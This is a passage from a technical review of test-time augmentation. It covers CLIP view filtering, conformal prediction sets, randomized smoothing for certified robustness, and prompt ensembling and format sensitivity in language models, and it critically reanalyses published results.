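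Part of this drop could come from how they picked the images, because the average of confident views is wrong exactly when those views mislead. To guard against this, they split each image's views in half, used one half to identify fixable errors and measured the AUC on the other. The split removes chance effects in individual crops, but both halves come from the same photograph. If CLIP confidently misclassifies a dog as a golf course because of the lawn in one half's crops, it will probably do the same in the other half. The result shows that the filter fails consistently on certain images, but it doesn't show that entropy is uninformative in general.

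On fixable errors, selection by entropy classified 20.2 percent of images correctly, compared with 17.2 percent for random selection and 84.0 percent for an oracle that used the true labels. This oracle exaggerates the possible gain, as does Kim and colleagues' oracle for choosing transformations.

Entropy doesn't depend on which class leads, so a crop that gives "dog" 0.9 can have the same entropy as one that gives "golf course" 0.9. To address this limitation, Sukumar and Thayasiyam added information that doesn't come from CLIP's output. They ranked crops by a mixture of low entropy and the share of the photograph each crop covers, favoring larger crops. Mean accuracy over 15 datasets rose from 63.2 to 64.2 percent, with gains on 14.

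The evidence for crop area is modest. The researchers used labelled images to tune the mixture and the number of views kept, while the entropy baseline had fixed settings, so part of the gain may come from keeping a different number of views. They tested 2,000 images per dataset, so the 0.3-point gain on ImageNet-A amounts to about six images. A different entropy formula, which needs no crop sizes, reached 63.6 percent, and adding crop area to it helped little.

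Their measurements also raise doubts about MTA's assumption. On fixable errors, views with more typical features were slightly less likely to be correct (AUC 0.454). They didn't test MTA itself.

### Calibration after filtering and voting

Unlike averaging probabilities, voting can give a confidence above the mean confidence of the views. If three views each give A a probability of 0.55, the average is 0.55, but A's vote share is 1. Vote shares are therefore a poor substitute for probabilities, particularly when the crops overlap and the model makes the same mistakes on them. Farina and colleagues measured calibration on individual views but did not report ECE for ZERO's votes.

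Prompt tuning also tends to raise confidence because it directly lowers entropy. Tuning on unlabelled images can lead to overconfident wrong predictions, according to *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025). The paper's method weights predictions by their reliability and reportedly outperforms earlier methods across 15 datasets.

*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a correction that needs no labels. If adaptation lowers a prediction's entropy below that of the single pass, the method raises the temperature for that image until the entropy returns to its single-pass level. This preserves any gain in accuracy. For example, if the single pass gives (0.70, 0.30) and the adapted model gives (0.90, 0.10), a temperature of about 2.6 returns the adapted prediction to (0.70, 0.30).

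This correction relies on the single-pass prediction being sensibly uncertain. Relying on that is reasonable for CLIP on ImageNet, where the single-pass ECE is low, but less so on ImageNet-A. The correction also can't soften a unanimous vote, because a probability of zero stays zero at any temperature.

### Where voting loses to a single pass

The clearest failure is on satellite images. On EuroSAT, whose images are labelled by land use, ZERO lowered accuracy from 42.0 to 34.3 percent, and MTA to 38.7 percent. CLIP classified only 35.2 percent of the confident views correctly. For one image of a forest, CLIP labelled all three of the most confident views "highway or road", with probabilities of 0.73 to 0.76.

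Farina and colleagues found a similar pattern on nine other datasets of specialized classes, such as aircraft models and pet breeds. ZERO tended to gain less where CLIP lost more accuracy on the confident views relative to the original images (rank correlation −0.95). On pet breeds, CLIP was 2.1 points less accurate on the views, and ZERO lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. On human actions, CLIP was 0.5 points more accurate on the views, and ZERO gained 2.5 points.

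Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, reran these methods under the same conditions, using AugMix to make the views. Besides CLIP with a ResNet-50, they tested SigLIP, a similar model trained with a different loss. The table gives mean accuracy in percent on ten specialized datasets, including EuroSAT, and on ImageNet with its four variants.

| Method | CLIP, specialized | CLIP, ImageNet sets | SigLIP, specialized | SigLIP, ImageNet sets |
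|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 55.8 | 44.2 | 73.9 | 69.0 |
| TPT | 57.8 | 47.2 | 74.1 | 69.9 |
| MTA | 56.8 | 47.2 | 73.4 | 73.0 |
| ZERO | 55.8 | 47.5 | 71.4 | 73.5 |

ZERO had the highest mean accuracy of the four methods on the ImageNet sets for both models, but on specialized datasets it gained nothing with CLIP and lost 2.5 points with SigLIP. Much of its average gain with SigLIP on the ImageNet sets came from ImageNet-A, where accuracy rose from 45.1 to 61.8 percent. Sheng and colleagues conclude that newer methods improve little on TPT's accuracy and that higher accuracy often comes with worse calibration or robustness.

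MTA's results have been more stable. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that MTA raised mean accuracy over 11 datasets from 65.2 to 66.6 percent, but accuracy on EuroSAT fell again, by 1.4 points.

Some methods in Sheng and colleagues' benchmark also learn from earlier test images, which makes them test-time adaptation. ECALP links similar test images and spreads labels between them. With CLIP, it reached 59.4 percent accuracy on the specialized datasets, the best result there. On ImageNet-A it reached only 22.3 percent, compared with 21.8 for a single pass and 29.9 for ZERO. BoostAdapter combines confident views of the current image with stored earlier images. It reached 58.6 percent on the specialized datasets and 48.1 percent on the ImageNet sets, higher than ZERO on both, but it needs a stream of related images, while ZERO can classify a single photograph.

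## Averaging with a guarantee: conformal prediction and randomized smoothing

The gains and losses described so far were measured on particular test sets, and a policy that helps on one can hurt on another, as ZERO did on satellite images. Two methods provide provable guarantees about predictions. Conformal prediction replaces the single predicted class with a set of classes that contains the true one at a chosen rate, and TTA can make those sets smaller. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of an image and calculates how much someone could alter the image without changing the result.

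### How conformal prediction chooses its sets

The user picks an acceptable error rate α. If α is 0.05, the prediction sets should contain the true class 95 percent of the time, a rate called coverage. The method also needs a trained classifier and n labelled images that were not used to train it.

Each class gets a score for how poorly it fits an image. One common score adds up the classifier's probabilities from the top class down to the class in question. The user calculates the score of the true class for every labelled image, sorts these n scores from lowest to highest, and takes the score at position

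$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new image, the set contains every class whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the scores for nine labelled images are 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.78, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.99. For 80 percent coverage, k is 8 and the threshold is 0.92. For 90 percent, k is 9 and the threshold is 0.99. The sets for a new image are then:

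| Class | Probability | Score | In the 80% set | In the 90% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| Dog | 0.25 | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |
| Wolf | 0.10 | 0.95 | No | Yes |
| Cat | 0.05 | 1.00 | No | No |

For 95 percent coverage, k would be 10, but there is no tenth score, so the set has to include every class. A useful 95 percent set requires at least 19 labelled images, and a useful 99 percent set requires at least 99.

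If the new image comes from the same source as the nine labelled ones, the score of its true class is equally likely to take any of the ten positions in the combined order. It therefore has a 0.8 probability of being among the eight lowest, which means it does not exceed the threshold. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated, although a poor classifier produces large sets.

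The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the labelled and new images is equally likely, so it can fail if the new images come from another camera or hospital. It also holds only on average, so coverage of 95 percent could mean 98 percent on nine tenths of the images and 68 percent on the rest. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the data.

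### Smaller sets with TTA

With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 99 percent coverage requires an average of 38 classes per image, too many to help most users. In *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (2025), Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues calculate the scores from a weighted average over views instead of a single pass. They learn one weight per view, as in AugTTA, and leave the rest of the conformal procedure unchanged.

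They tested on a random half of each dataset. They used 20 percent of the other half to learn the weights and 80 percent to set the threshold, which on ImageNet meant 5,000 and 20,000 images. The coverage guarantee still holds because the weights are fixed before the threshold is calculated, so the labelled images that set the threshold go through the same steps as new images. If they had used the same images for both, the weights would probably suit those images better than new ones, which would make their scores, and therefore the threshold, too low.

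For the same reason, a user can't set the threshold on single-pass predictions and apply it to averaged ones. *Effect of Data Augmentation on Conformal Prediction for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) likewise warns that data augmentation can break exchangeability and void the guarantee.

The table gives the average number of classes per set for a ResNet-50. iNaturalist contains photographs of 10,000 species, and CUB-Birds covers 200 kinds of bird. The scores use RAPS, a variant that penalizes low-ranked classes.

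| Dataset | Coverage | Single pass | 12 transformations, learned weights | Crop and flip, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99% | 37.8 | 31.2 | 31.7 |
| ImageNet | 95% | 5.64 | 4.89 | 4.91 |
| ImageNet | 90% | 2.55 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| iNaturalist | 99% | 61.4 | 53.2 | 54.2 |
| iNaturalist | 95% | 7.99 | 6.68 | 6.45 |
| iNaturalist | 90% | 2.91 | 2.63 | 2.61 |
| CUB-Birds | 99% | 15.3 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
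| CUB-Birds | 95% | 3.62 | 3.57 | 3.25 |
| CUB-Birds | 90% | 2.04 | 1.89 | 1.88 |

Learned weights made the prediction sets 9 to 17 percent smaller on ImageNet and iNaturalist, and coverage stayed at or slightly above the promised rate. Results on the bird dataset were less consistent, perhaps because it had fewer than 3,000 images for both learning the weights and setting the threshold. A plain average over the original image, one crop and one flip did about as well as the learned weights, which are the paper's focus. The plain average needs three passes through the model instead of 13, and no labelled images for learning weights.

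TTA also helped larger networks. At 99 percent coverage, it reduced the average set from 33.6 to 25.7 classes for ResNet-101 and from 29.6 to 23.6 for ResNet-152. ResNet-101 with TTA therefore had smaller sets than ResNet-152 without it, but it needed many more passes. At 90 percent coverage, the two were nearly equal (2.10 and 2.11 classes).

Within ImageNet, sets shrank most for the classes that started with the largest ones, with a correlation of 0.89 between a class's original set size and its reduction. Some correlation is expected, since large sets have more room to shrink. On CUB-Birds at 95 percent coverage, however, most classes ended up with larger sets, and the easier classes benefited instead.

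On ImageNet, TTA raised accuracy only from 76.1 to 77.1 percent, and it corrected the top prediction for only 3 percent of the images whose conformal sets shrank. Most of the reduction in set size came from images whose true class moved up the ranking without reaching the top, for example from 200th place to 100th. Such a move doesn't change accuracy, but the conformal set can then leave out many of the wrong classes that had ranked higher.

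Results with APS, the score without the penalty, were more mixed. The 12 transformations reduced the average ImageNet set at 99 percent coverage from 98.5 to 69.0 classes. But a crop and a flip with learned weights increased the average iNaturalist set from 131.7 to 144.1 classes.

Smaller sets may also have made coverage less even. The researchers grouped the images by set size and measured how far the worst group's coverage was from the promised rate. On ImageNet at 90 percent coverage, this gap averaged 13 percentage points with a single pass and 32 with TTA. Coverage can't exceed 90 percent by more than ten points, so a 32-point gap means the worst group's sets contained the true class only about 58 percent of the time. That group may be small. The researchers report no significant loss, but the increase is large compared with the variation between their runs.

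On four types of image corruption, coverage fell below the guaranteed rate both with and without TTA. The prediction sets were still smaller with TTA, and coverage was no lower.

More recent work addresses uneven coverage and the need for labelled data. *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations* (2025) uses transformed inputs to check whether harder images get larger prediction sets. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) criticizes the usual split of labelled data between training and threshold-setting as wasteful. Learning TTA weights requires a further split, which is another reason to try a plain average first.

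### Randomized smoothing

Conformal coverage assumes that nobody picks images to defeat the classifier. An attacker can often create an adversarial input, a photograph changed so slightly that a person sees no difference but the network assigns it to another class. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that stronger attacks later broke most defences that came without a proof of robustness.

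Randomized smoothing is TTA with random noise as the only transformation and a vote instead of an average. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $f$ is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier predicts

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\bigl(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\bigr), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I).$$

Let A be the most common class among the noisy copies, with probability $p_A$, and B the second most common, with probability $p_B$. If an attacker alters the image by a distance d (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), how far can A's share of the votes fall?

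In the worst case, only the noise along the direction of the attack matters. Put the original image at position 0 on a line in that direction and the altered image at position d. The noisy copies of the original then follow a normal distribution around 0 with standard deviation s. Cohen and colleagues prove that the classifier most vulnerable to this attack labels a copy A whenever its position is below $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The attack moves the centre of the copies to d, so A's share falls to

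$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{s}\right).$$

By the same reasoning, B's share can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/s)$. A stays ahead as long as $\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/s$ is greater than $\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/s$, which means that d must be less than

$$R = \frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

This distance is the certified radius. For s = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.80 and $p_B$ = 0.15, the radius is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.04) = 0.47. An alteration of size 0.25 would leave A with at least 63 percent of the votes and B with at most 30 percent. At size 0.47, A and B could each have 46 percent.

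The result holds for any classifier $f$, and Cohen and colleagues show that the two probabilities alone are not enough to guarantee a larger radius. The result guarantees that the prediction stays the same within the radius, but the prediction may still be wrong.

Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. If the attacker spread a change of 0.5 evenly over a 224×224 colour image, each value would change by a third of a level.

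### Samples, noise training and lost accuracy

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its probability that holds with 99.9 percent confidence. They assume that all remaining votes go to one rival, which simplifies the radius to $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If 80 percent of the copies vote for A at s = 0.5, 100 copies certify a radius of about 0.20, and 100,000 certify about 0.41. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of only about 3.8 times the noise level.

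The base classifier also has to recognize noisy images. Training on clean photographs doesn't prepare it for them, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with the same noise they used at test time. Training with a different noise level lowered certified accuracy, and too little noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet images. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the prediction is right and the certified radius is at least the one listed. Each row uses the noise level that worked best for that radius.

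| Radius | Noise level | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76 percent of ImageNet images correctly, so even the lowest noise level reduces accuracy by about nine percentage points. More noise makes larger radii possible but obscures more of the image.

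Certifying one image took 110 seconds. A prediction without a radius needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100. The method abstains when the two leading classes are too close in the vote, to avoid returning the wrong winner. At a noise level of 0.25, it abstained on 12 percent of images with 100 copies, 4 percent with 1,000 and 1 percent with 10,000. Going from 100 to 10,000 copies raised the share of correct answers only from 65 to 69 percent, because most of the abstentions were on images that the smoothed classifier got wrong anyway. An attacker could still force many abstentions by altering images until two classes nearly tie.

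### Flips and crops under attack

Ordinary TTA has no comparable guarantee. An average over a fixed list of flips and crops is a deterministic function of the image, and its output can change sharply when the pixels change slightly. An attacker who knows the list can search for one alteration that makes the network misclassify most of the views. Averaging over Gaussian noise prevents sharp changes because the distributions of noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, so the classifier's votes on them can't differ much.

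Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, measured how much averaging predictions over flips and crops improves accuracy under adversarial attack. They used fixed views so that the attacks could target the averaged prediction. For an undefended ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaging raised accuracy under a weak attack from 16.2 to 29.8 percent, compared with 93.4 percent on unaltered images. On networks already trained to resist attacks, it added an average of 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100.

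These figures measure only the networks' performance against the four attacks in a standard test suite, and a stronger attack could lower them. Randomized smoothing can provide a certificate when flips and crops are used, because its theorem allows any base classifier, including one that averages over them. Pérez and colleagues report that adding flips and crops to randomized smoothing raised the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 by 10 percent.

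Researchers can also certify predictions against particular transformations by randomizing the transformation itself. *TSS* (2020) reports certified ImageNet accuracy of 70.0 percent for brightness changes of up to 40 percent, 30.4 percent for rotations of up to 30 degrees, and 26.4 percent for changes of scale of up to 30 percent. A certified network can still be less accurate under attack than an ordinary one. Under the strongest scaling attacks in the paper, the certified network was right on 36.4 percent of images and the ordinary network on 49.8 percent. For brightness, the certified network was right on 70.4 percent and the ordinary network on 18.4 percent.

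### Stronger certificates since 2019

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) avoided training the classifier on noisy images by cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model before classifying it. Certified ImageNet accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose to 71.1 percent, compared with 57 percent for the best earlier method, and accuracy on unaltered images was 82.8 percent. Part of the gain probably comes from the classifier, a large vision transformer that scores 88.6 percent on ordinary images. The advantage disappeared at larger radii. At 3.0, the method certified 13.1 percent of images, compared with 23.4 percent for an earlier method.

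The number of passes remains the main obstacle. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts it at thousands to tens of thousands per image, and also criticizes the certificates because they can be wrong, although usually in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases. The paper instead builds networks whose output provably can't change faster than a set rate, which gives a certificate without sampling. Others are trying to make smoothing faster, as in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), or to reduce the computation it needs by giving up some of the guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), for example, proposes certificates that hold on average over images, like conformal coverage.

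Smoothing can also protect conformal sets from attack. Gendler and colleagues proposed the first such method in 2021. According to *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024), it averages each score over noisy copies and raises the threshold by the most that an attacker could add to a score. If the averaged score is converted with $\Phi^{-1}$, altering the image by a distance d changes the converted score by at most d/s. With s = 0.5 and d = 0.25, a threshold of 0.90 therefore rises to about 0.96, which makes the sets larger. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) notes that Gaussian smoothing preserves exchangeability, so the two guarantees are compatible.

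The original guarantee had a flaw, however, and according to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), the corrected version often produces trivial sets, which contain every class. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the computation by using only one noisy copy of each image. Earlier methods ensured that a set containing the true class before an attack would still contain it afterwards, but the single-copy method ensures coverage only on average over the random noise. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can therefore break this guarantee.

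## From transformed images to reworded prompts

A language model can answer reworded or reformatted versions of one question, just as a classifier can label flipped or cropped copies of one image. If the model chooses from a fixed list of options, the user can average each option's probability across versions or count votes, as with images. Researchers call this prompt ensembling because the text a model receives is its prompt.

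Combining prompts takes little extra computation with CLIP. *SecPE* (2025) describes how CLIP adds up an image's similarity to several descriptions of each class and picks the class with the highest total. A language model has to process each version of a question separately, so ten prompts need ten runs.

### Turning agreement into confidence

Some commercial models return an answer without a probability. Two companion papers that share an author estimate the missing confidence by querying the model repeatedly. In *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries*, Pitas and Arbel (2024) sent transformed copies of each image to a classifier. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) gave language models several wordings of multiple-choice questions. Both methods start from the share of versions that produce the same answer.

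That share is not automatically a good probability. Suppose there are two classes and the logit for A exceeds the logit for B by a margin m. The softmax then gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Transforming the image changes the margin by a random amount, and the classifier still answers A as long as the margin stays positive. If these changes follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation a, the share of copies labelled A is $p_A = \Phi(m/a)$. Solving for m gives

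$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)}}.$$

Pitas and Arbel fit the constant a on labelled images. If eight of ten copies agree, the confidence is 0.70 with a = 1 and 0.9998 with a = 10. They tried no values between 1 and 10, so the fit was coarse. A unanimous vote gives a confidence of 1 whatever the value of a.

For language models, Yang and colleagues assume that the changes follow a standard logistic distribution instead. Its cumulative distribution function is the two-class softmax, so the share of agreeing answers equals the model's probability and there is no constant to fit. Eight matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.8. The model itself reworded each question ten times in one of four styles, which ranged from replacing words with synonyms to adding detail. The answer options stayed the same.

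The table shows results for rotated images and reworded questions. ARC is a collection of school science questions, divided into an easy set and a challenging set. Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B are language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. "Single" means one answer with an assumed confidence of 100 percent.

| Model and test | Copies | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, copies | ECE, single | ECE, copies | Brier, single | Brier, copies | Brier, constant confidence |
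|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, CIFAR-100 | 10 | 75.9% | 73.1% | 0.241 | 0.047 | 0.482 | 0.427 | 0.423 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 93.7% | 93.2% | 0.063 | 0.028 | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.122 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 2 | 85.3% | 84.3% | 0.147 | 0.128 | 0.295 | 0.290 | 0.272 |
| Mistral 7B, ARC-Challenge, synonyms | 10 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 0.258 | 0.120 | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.427 |
| Llama 2 13B, ARC-Challenge, synonyms | 10 | 50.8% | 44.5% | 0.492 | 0.084 | 0.983 | 0.714 | 0.661 |
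| Llama 2 13B, ARC-Easy, expanded | 10 | 61.7% | 52.4% | 0.383 | 0.078 | 0.767 | 0.552 | 0.570 |

The large drops in ECE mostly reflect an easy baseline. A model that is always 100 percent confident has an ECE equal to its error rate, so almost any reduction in confidence lowers it. A stricter baseline would query the model once per example and give every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy on some labelled examples. Its ECE would be close to zero without any extra queries. The last column gives this baseline's Brier score, calculated from the single-answer accuracies with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other classes. The baseline beats the copies in four of the six rows, and it beats the best style of rewording in eight of the nine combinations of language model and dataset.

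Agreement between copies still helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which a constant confidence cannot do. The probability that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.81 for MobileNet on CIFAR-100 and 0.85 for Mistral on ARC-Challenge, compared with 0.50 for a constant. The copies do poorly on the Brier score largely because the combined answers are less accurate. A user could avoid that loss by keeping the answer to the original input and using the copies only to decide how far to trust it.

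A classifier can have a low ECE even when its confidences barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In one refinement, Pitas and Arbel replaced the normal curve in the formula with one learned from CIFAR-10, then applied the revised formula to noisy copies of CIFAR-100 images. For MobileNet, the ECE fell from 0.165 to 0.010, but the probability of ranking a right answer above a wrong one fell from 0.71 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

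Rewording lowered accuracy much more than rotation did. Rotation lowered it by 0.5 to 3.6 points, while rewording lowered it in 34 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and style, by up to 27 points. Yang and colleagues suspect that some rewordings destroyed the meaning of the question, and one of their examples supports this. The original question asks which part of the digestive system first changes food chemically, and the answer is saliva in the mouth. The expanded version adds the phrase "through enzyme secretion", which points towards the two wrong options that mention enzymes.

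They also report that the Brier score was best with about five rewordings and then got slightly worse. Mattei and Garreau's result implies that adding more random rewordings can't worsen the expected Brier score of a plain average of votes. The slight worsening may therefore be noise, or may come from how the remaining probability was divided among the other options.

### How much the format matters

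Changing a prompt's formatting can alter a language model's answers even when the words stay the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the instructions and worked examples for 53 tasks the same and varied only the punctuation, spacing, capitalization and option numbering. For example, the labels "Passage" and "Answer" could be on separate lines or on one line with bars between them.

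With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 over 320 formats. Larger models, more worked examples and training to follow instructions did not eliminate the gap between formats.

A prompt format that suited one model often did not suit another. If either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14 percent chance that the other led by at least two points in a different format. Published comparisons of language models can therefore depend on the prompt format, much as early ImageNet comparisons depended on the number of crops.

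Newer models have the same weakness, although minor changes sometimes have little effect. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Numbering the options or putting their letters in parentheses changed accuracy by less than one point, but placing the options before the question lowered it from 61.5 to 44.5 percent. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a routing component in a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. Small changes in wording had little effect, but putting the question before the documents hurt performance more.

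The best order also varies between models. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models could tell if an item belonged to a set. Some did much better when the prompt gave the set first, and others when it gave the item first. In one condition of *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.65 with its best prompt template and 0.47 with its worst. The Llama models in these tests are small, so their scores are weak evidence about the largest current systems.

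Averaging over formats protects a user from an unlucky choice, but it doesn't necessarily beat the best single format. Once someone has found a better prompt, using it takes less computation than averaging. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) added phrases typical of robust prompts to existing prompts. On code writing, the average rating from an AI judge rose from 77.2 to 83.2, and the standard deviation fell from 13.0 to 7.7.

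### Averaging at every token

Votes are hard to count when a model writes free text. Three versions of a question about a photograph might produce "a red bus", "red bus" and "The bus is red", which a simple program would count as three different answers. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025) avoided this by combining predictions while the model was writing its answer. The models they studied take an image and a question and generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

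Their method makes N altered versions of the image and question. At step j, the model computes a probability for every possible next token v under each version, and the program averages them:

$$\bar p_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(v \mid I_i, t_i, y_{<j}).$$

Here $I_i$ and $t_i$ are the altered image and text, and $y_{<j}$ is the answer so far. The program picks the token with the highest average, adds it to the answer under all N versions, and moves on to the next step.

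Suppose three versions give these probabilities for the first token of an answer:

| Version | "Paris" | "The" | "It" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.48** | **0.30** | **0.22** |

If the model answered the three versions of the prompt separately, each answer would begin with a different word. "Paris" scores highest on average, so the model continues all three versions from that word.

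Kaya and colleagues tested SmolVLM2-2.2B on 1,000 examples from each of nine benchmarks. With eight altered versions of each input, token averaging raised the mean score from 43.8 to 47.9, while a vote over complete answers to the same kind of inputs scored 40.9.

Both figures depend heavily on answer formats. On AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams, voting scored only 3.6 percent, far below random guessing, while a single pass scored 68.5. The voting run must have failed when answers were extracted or matched. On the benchmarks OCRVQA and GQA, the single pass scored zero. Both accept only an exact match with the reference answer, so the model probably gave its answers in the wrong form, and altering the prompt may have corrected the form rather than the content. COCO scores captions by their overlap with reference captions, so its scores also depend on style and length. The table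 therefore includes means without these benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores.

| Method | All nine | Without AI2D | Without AI2D, OCRVQA, GQA and COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 43.8 | 40.7 | 63.4 |
| Vote over eight samples, unchanged input | 36.4 | 40.6 | 63.2 |
| Vote over eight altered inputs | 40.9 | 45.5 | 64.7 |
| Token averaging, eight altered inputs | 47.9 | 45.2 | 65.7 |

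Without AI2D, voting over altered inputs did as well as token averaging. On the five benchmarks in the last column, token averaging beat voting by one point and the single pass by 2.3 points. Most of the 2.3-point gain came from AMBER, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 68.7 to 75.4 percent.

### Changes to the image or to the text

Kaya and colleagues also used 16 versions to test which alterations mattered. The image changes included rotation, blur, noise and altered brightness. They changed the text by adding typing errors, splitting or deleting words and swapping sentences, and then repeated the original prompt after the words "In other words".

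| Alterations | All nine benchmarks | Same five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (single pass) | 43.8 | 63.4 |
| Image only | 43.5 | 62.7 |
| Text only | 48.2 | 66.2 |
| Text and strong image changes | 48.3 | 66.0 |
| Text and image, original prompt not repeated | 45.1 | 59.6 |

The image transformations added almost nothing. On AMBER, for example, changing only the text gave a higher score than changing both text and images (77.3 against 75.9 percent), although the paper claims that changing both beats changing either alone on every benchmark. Kaya and colleagues suggest that the model compresses images so strongly that small visual changes disappear, while the text determines what kind of answer it gives. The result may not apply to other models or views, since generated views helped LLaVA-1.5 in Bai and colleagues' experiment.

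When the original prompt wasn't repeated in each version, the five-benchmark mean fell below that of a single pass, which fits Yang and colleagues' finding that reworded questions alone lower accuracy. But with the repetition, every version contains the question twice. The paper doesn't report a single pass with a doubled prompt, so part of the gain may come from the new prompt rather than from averaging.

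The settings transferred poorly to other models. With Ovis2, another family of vision-language models, the mean score rose for all four sizes tested, by 0.2 to 2.0 points. Most of the gain came from the GQA benchmark, where the smallest model went from 30.0 to 54.3 percent. With GQA excluded, three of the four models did worse than in a single pass, and the smallest lost 2.9 points.

Running sixteen versions took 4.77 seconds per question on an A100 graphics card, compared with 1.43 seconds for one, and increased peak memory from 4.6 to 8.75 gigabytes. Running them one after another saves memory but takes longer. Kaya and colleagues also tried a form of test-time adaptation that briefly retrains the model on its own averaged answers. It reached a mean of 50.3 but did worse than a single pass on three benchmarks, including AI2D.

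### Repeated sampling from one prompt

Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, because they can pick each token at random according to its probability. Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and others introduced in 2022, samples several chains of reasoning this way and takes the most common final answer. Like TTA, it uses a vote, but it doesn't change the input.

If the answer is a single token with no reasoning before it, repeated sampling only estimates probabilities the model has already computed. A vote over many samples then gives the same answer as picking the most probable token once. Reasoning makes a difference because several chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer. Suppose the most probable chain has a probability of 0.4 and ends in a wrong answer, while two others, each with a probability of 0.3, end in the right one. Following the most probable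 chain gives the wrong answer, but a vote over many samples favours the right one by 60 to 40.

Sampling can't average out an error caused by the prompt's format, since every sample shares that format. Changing the prompt can, but it may also change the question. Yang and colleagues' results reflect this trade-off. They compared rewording with repeated sampling, where the model chose each token from the 40 most probable. Sampling the unchanged question gave a better Brier score than the best style of rewording in five of nine combinations of model and dataset, including all three with Llama 2 13B. On ARC-Challenge, for example, that model scored 0.679 with sampling and 0.714 with the best rewording (lower is better). The paper's conclusion that well-chosen rewordings match or outperform the other methods on all metrics is therefore too strong.

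In Kaya and colleagues' tests, voting over samples from the unchanged input did no better than a single pass on the five benchmarks, while voting over altered inputs gained 1.3 points. These benchmarks mostly require short answers, so they provide little evidence about long chains of reasoning, which self-consistency was designed for.

### Limits of the analogy

Flipping an image moves every pixel to a known place, so software can undo it, and a person can usually decide in advance whether it preserves the label. When a model rewords a prompt, the effect has to be checked for each question. Changes to a prompt's format are more like flips because they keep the words and follow fixed rules.

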